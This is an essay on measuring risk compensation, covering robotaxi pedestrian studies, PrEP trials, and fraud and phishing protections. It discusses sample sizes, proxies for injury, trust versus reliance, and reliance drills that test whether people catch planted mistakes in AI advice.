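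*Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (Toh, Lépine and colleagues, 2025) reports a staggered trial in Dakar that assigned 500 women to early or delayed referral for PrEP. It found no sign of risk compensation three to eight months later. Women referred early were 11 percentage points more likely to report using a condom with all of their last three clients. But the analysis included only 308 of the 500 women, and referral raised PrEP use by 35 percentage points, whereas the plan had assumed that 82 percent of eligible women would take it. Women who had just been counselled about safe sex may also have overstated their condom use. For these reasons, the trial could easily have missed a moderate loss of caution.

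For robotaxis, the unit would be a district or a city, and the numbers per unit are discouragingly small. *Evidence Over Ideology* (2026) compares three London neighbourhoods that closed streets to through traffic with similar areas that did not. The estimated change in serious injuries was one fewer in the first, one more in the second and none in the third. A fourth neighbourhood had too little data to analyse. Authorities often act after an unusually bad year, and the next year usually looks better whatever they do. To avoid crediting the closures with that improvement, the analysis combines each area's earlier count with the number expected from similar places.

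Pedestrians also keep their habits when they leave the area where robotaxis operate. If people who learn to trust robotaxis downtown then cross less carefully in the suburbs used for comparison, injuries rise there and the robotaxis look better than they are. Comparing whole cities makes this spillover easier to detect but leaves far fewer units to compare.

### Repeating the measurement

A study in the first month of a rollout mostly measures people's surprise at the new technology. Jenness and colleagues think that hardly any of the drivers they watched had encountered an automated vehicle before, and they expect behaviour to change as the cars become familiar. Toh and colleagues note that risk compensation seems more evident in recent PrEP studies, which would make sense if people become less cautious once they learn how well the drugs work.

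Following the same people for a year or more shows whether they become less cautious with experience, but the results can mislead. The most careful people may be the most willing to keep answering questionnaires. The protection also changes, so a pedestrian who steps out sooner in the second year may be responding sensibly to better brakes. To allow for these changes, researchers can record the software version at each encounter and repeat an identical test, such as a video of the same approaching car, every few months. They can also compare long-term residents with new ones, who meet the current software without that experience.

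### Proxies for injury

Because injuries are rare, most studies measure something more common that should correlate with them, such as the accepted gap or the post-encroachment time. But these measures can worsen without injuries increasing. In the first example, unsafe entries doubled but injuries halved, because the cars had become four times better at avoiding people. Counting only unsafe entries would have wrongly suggested that injuries had risen.

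The choice of threshold for a dangerous gap can reverse the answer. Alhuraish and colleagues found that 68 percent of drivers who cut in front of a Waymo left less than 10 metres, compared with 52 percent of those who cut in front of other vehicles. But gaps below 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, which also slowed down more afterwards, restoring some of the space.

Post-encroachment time can mislead when a study leaves out some encounters. Del Re and colleagues calculated it only for people who crossed in front of the robot. It averaged 3.4 seconds with a warning and 3.0 without, a difference that was not significant. But this comparison excluded 15 of the 82 encounters with a warning, the ones in which the warning had worked best, because the person had stopped to let the robot pass.

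The number of suspicious messages that employees report is also hard to interpret. It may fall because employees have stopped looking or because the filter is letting fewer through. It may rise because they are more vigilant or because they are reporting more harmless messages. An organization can send a known number of test messages and measure the share that employees report. Counting the harmless messages they report shows whether false alarms have increased too.

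Proxies for injuries, such as the gap in traffic that pedestrians accept when crossing, are most reliable when vehicles fail to stop as often as they did before. If pedestrians start accepting shorter gaps in front of ordinary cars after robotaxis arrive, injuries should rise, because the drivers of those cars have not become any better at stopping. Accepted gaps are therefore more useful for detecting whether reduced caution has spread to ordinary cars than for judging the robotaxis themselves.

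### How many encounters a study needs

A rough formula gives the number of crossings required in each of two groups of equal size:

crossings per group ≈ 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the injury rates in the two groups. The 7.85 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The table compares counting injuries, at an assumed starting rate of one per million crossings, with counting unsafe entries, at 10 per 1,000. The injury rate is an illustration, not an estimate.

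| Rise to detect | Injuries needed in both groups together | Crossings per group, counting injuries | Crossings per group, counting unsafe entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling | 70 | 24 million | 2,400 |
| 50 percent | 200 | 79 million | 7,900 |
| 20 percent | 950 | 430 million | 43,000 |
| 5.6 percent | 10,700 | 5.2 billion | 520,000 |

The number of injuries researchers need depends almost entirely on the size of the change. The rarer injuries are, the longer researchers must wait for them, and *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash at any given moment of driving between one in a billion and one in a million. Cameras at a few busy junctions could record 43,000 crossings fairly quickly, but researchers would need more crossings than the table gives because many would be by the same people at the same spots.

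Waymo has reported seven injured pedestrians in 271 million miles. At that rate, detecting a doubling would take about 900 million miles before the change and as many after it. Using all reported crashes would take far fewer miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. At that rate, about 77 million miles both before and after the change would be enough to detect a 20 percent rise.

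But the same figures imply 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. If the company shifted its driving from Phoenix to Austin, its overall rate could more than triple even if nobody behaved differently. Before-and-after comparisons therefore have to be made within each city.

Spillover poses the opposite problem. Ordinary cars injure enough pedestrians for a 5.6 percent change to be detectable in principle, but other factors, such as a change in reporting, could easily produce a change that small. IIHS estimates that around a third of injury crashes go unreported. If the reported share rose from 67 to 71 percent, recorded injuries would go up by 6 percent with no more people hurt.

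Medical researchers face a similar problem. Dunn and Glidden cite a calculation that a trial would need 844 infections, or about 19,000 people followed for two years, to show that a new PrEP drug is no more than 25 percent worse than the existing one. They call this infeasible and suggest paying more attention to absolute differences. In their invented example, two groups of equal size take the drugs, and 15 people are infected on the new drug and 8 on the old one. The new drug could be five times worse in relative terms, but it would cause at most 3.3 extra infections per 1,000 people a year.

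Whether seven extra infections with the new drug matter depends on how many there would have been with no drug. Seven is about a third of 20 infections, but only 3 or 4 percent of 200. The same reasoning applies to lost caution. A study too small to estimate the offset ratio precisely may still show that it is well below 1.

### Perceived and actual protection

Total harm depends on whether people exaggerate the improvement in their protection, so researchers need to measure beliefs in units they can compare with the real failure rate. A trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't allow that comparison. Researchers can instead ask, "If 100 people stepped out 15 metres in front of this car at 30 mph, how many would it hit?" and compare the answers with the true figure for the same distance and speed, taken from a test track or the company's records.

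People are poor at distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure from a one-in-a-million chance, so for very reliable systems it may work better to ask what the system can and can't do. Researchers could ask pedestrians to mark the shortest distance at which they think a robotaxi could still stop. Anyone who marks a point inside the physical stopping distance has a dangerous belief, whatever they think of the software. Researchers could also ask bank customers which kinds of payment their bank screens. They have to ask these questions both before and after the rollout to learn whether people exaggerate the improvement.

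Knowing what people believe still does not tell us what they do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates trust, a state of mind, from reliance, an action, and notes that people may also rely on a system to save time or effort. In a virtual-reality study summarised in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *In a Simulation, Pedestrians Crossing the Road* (2022), twenty people felt safer when the person in an AV's driving seat looked attentive than when that person was distracted or absent. But their crossing depended mostly on the gap between vehicles and whether the car was yielding. A survey alone would have suggested a larger effect on behaviour than the experiment found.

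### Testing remedies

An operator could publish its system's failure rate. A bank might test this by telling one randomly chosen group of customers that its software misses one fraudulent payment in 20, another only that the software protects them, and a third nothing. It would then compare the groups' beliefs, how often they confirm a payee's details, and their losses. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which indicators of a system's certainty changed how much people relied on it. In Chen and colleagues' phishing experiments, however, a written description of a detector's reliability changed people's stated trust but not their behaviour, so a bank that measured only beliefs could wrongly conclude that publishing the rate had worked.

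Telling customers the software's true failure rate can also increase fraud. Suppose the true rate in the bank example is 5 percent. A customer who thought it was 0.2 percent becomes more careful after the announcement and suffers 0.020 fewer frauds a month, while one who thought it was 20 percent becomes less careful and suffers 0.0025 more. If all customers were of these two kinds, the announcement would reduce total fraud only if more than one in nine had thought the rate was 0.2 percent. Customers who become less careful do save time, so the trial should record the time people spend checking as well as the money they lose.

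Another way to limit lost caution is to make the protection less conspicuous. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* gives the example of steel beams inside car doors, which most drivers do not know about and so cannot respond to. Unmarked robotaxis would be harder to exploit. But if people know that some cars are automated and cannot tell which, they may be a little less careful in front of every car. In the earlier example, if a tenth of cars were unmarked AVs, a rise of about 8 percent in unsafe entries in front of all cars would cancel the benefit.

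A company could test this by marking its cars as self-driving in some districts but not in others, and counting injuries from all vehicles in both. The public might object to the unmarked cars, because cautious people couldn't choose to keep their distance from them. According to HERE, a company that makes digital maps for vehicles, a university survey of 4,800 people in Britain found that 87 percent wanted it to be clear when a vehicle is driving itself.

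In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose secretly planting mistakes in the advice an AI system gives to workers such as doctors, to see whether they notice. The organisation running the drill chooses a mistake that people ought to catch and weighs realism against the danger of leaving it in place. It then stops anyone who falls for the mistake, checks for harm and explains the exercise. They compare this to sending employees fake phishing emails, and warn that drills could make people anxious, drive them to unmonitored AI tools, or leave them trusting good advice too little.

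On one definition, people are over-reliant only if they would have done better alone. A drill therefore needs a comparison group working without the AI, or the organisation will blame the AI for mistakes people would have made anyway. To test whether drills help, an organisation would have to assign them at random and measure, long afterwards, how people handle unfamiliar kinds of mistake. A short trial is not enough, because in Lain and colleagues' two experiments a training page helped in the one that lasted six weeks but did harm in the one that lasted 15 months. If the organisation stops people just in time, they may also conclude that somebody will always step in.

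Drills are harder to arrange for bystanders than for employees. An employer can make drills a condition of the job, but a bank would need its customers' consent to send them fake invoices, and would have to block any payment they made. A robotaxi company cannot stage a failure in front of passers-by. It could invite residents to a simulator and show them one car that does not stop. Street cameras could then be used to check whether people in their neighbourhood cross more carefully over the following months than people in neighbourhoods that received no invitation.
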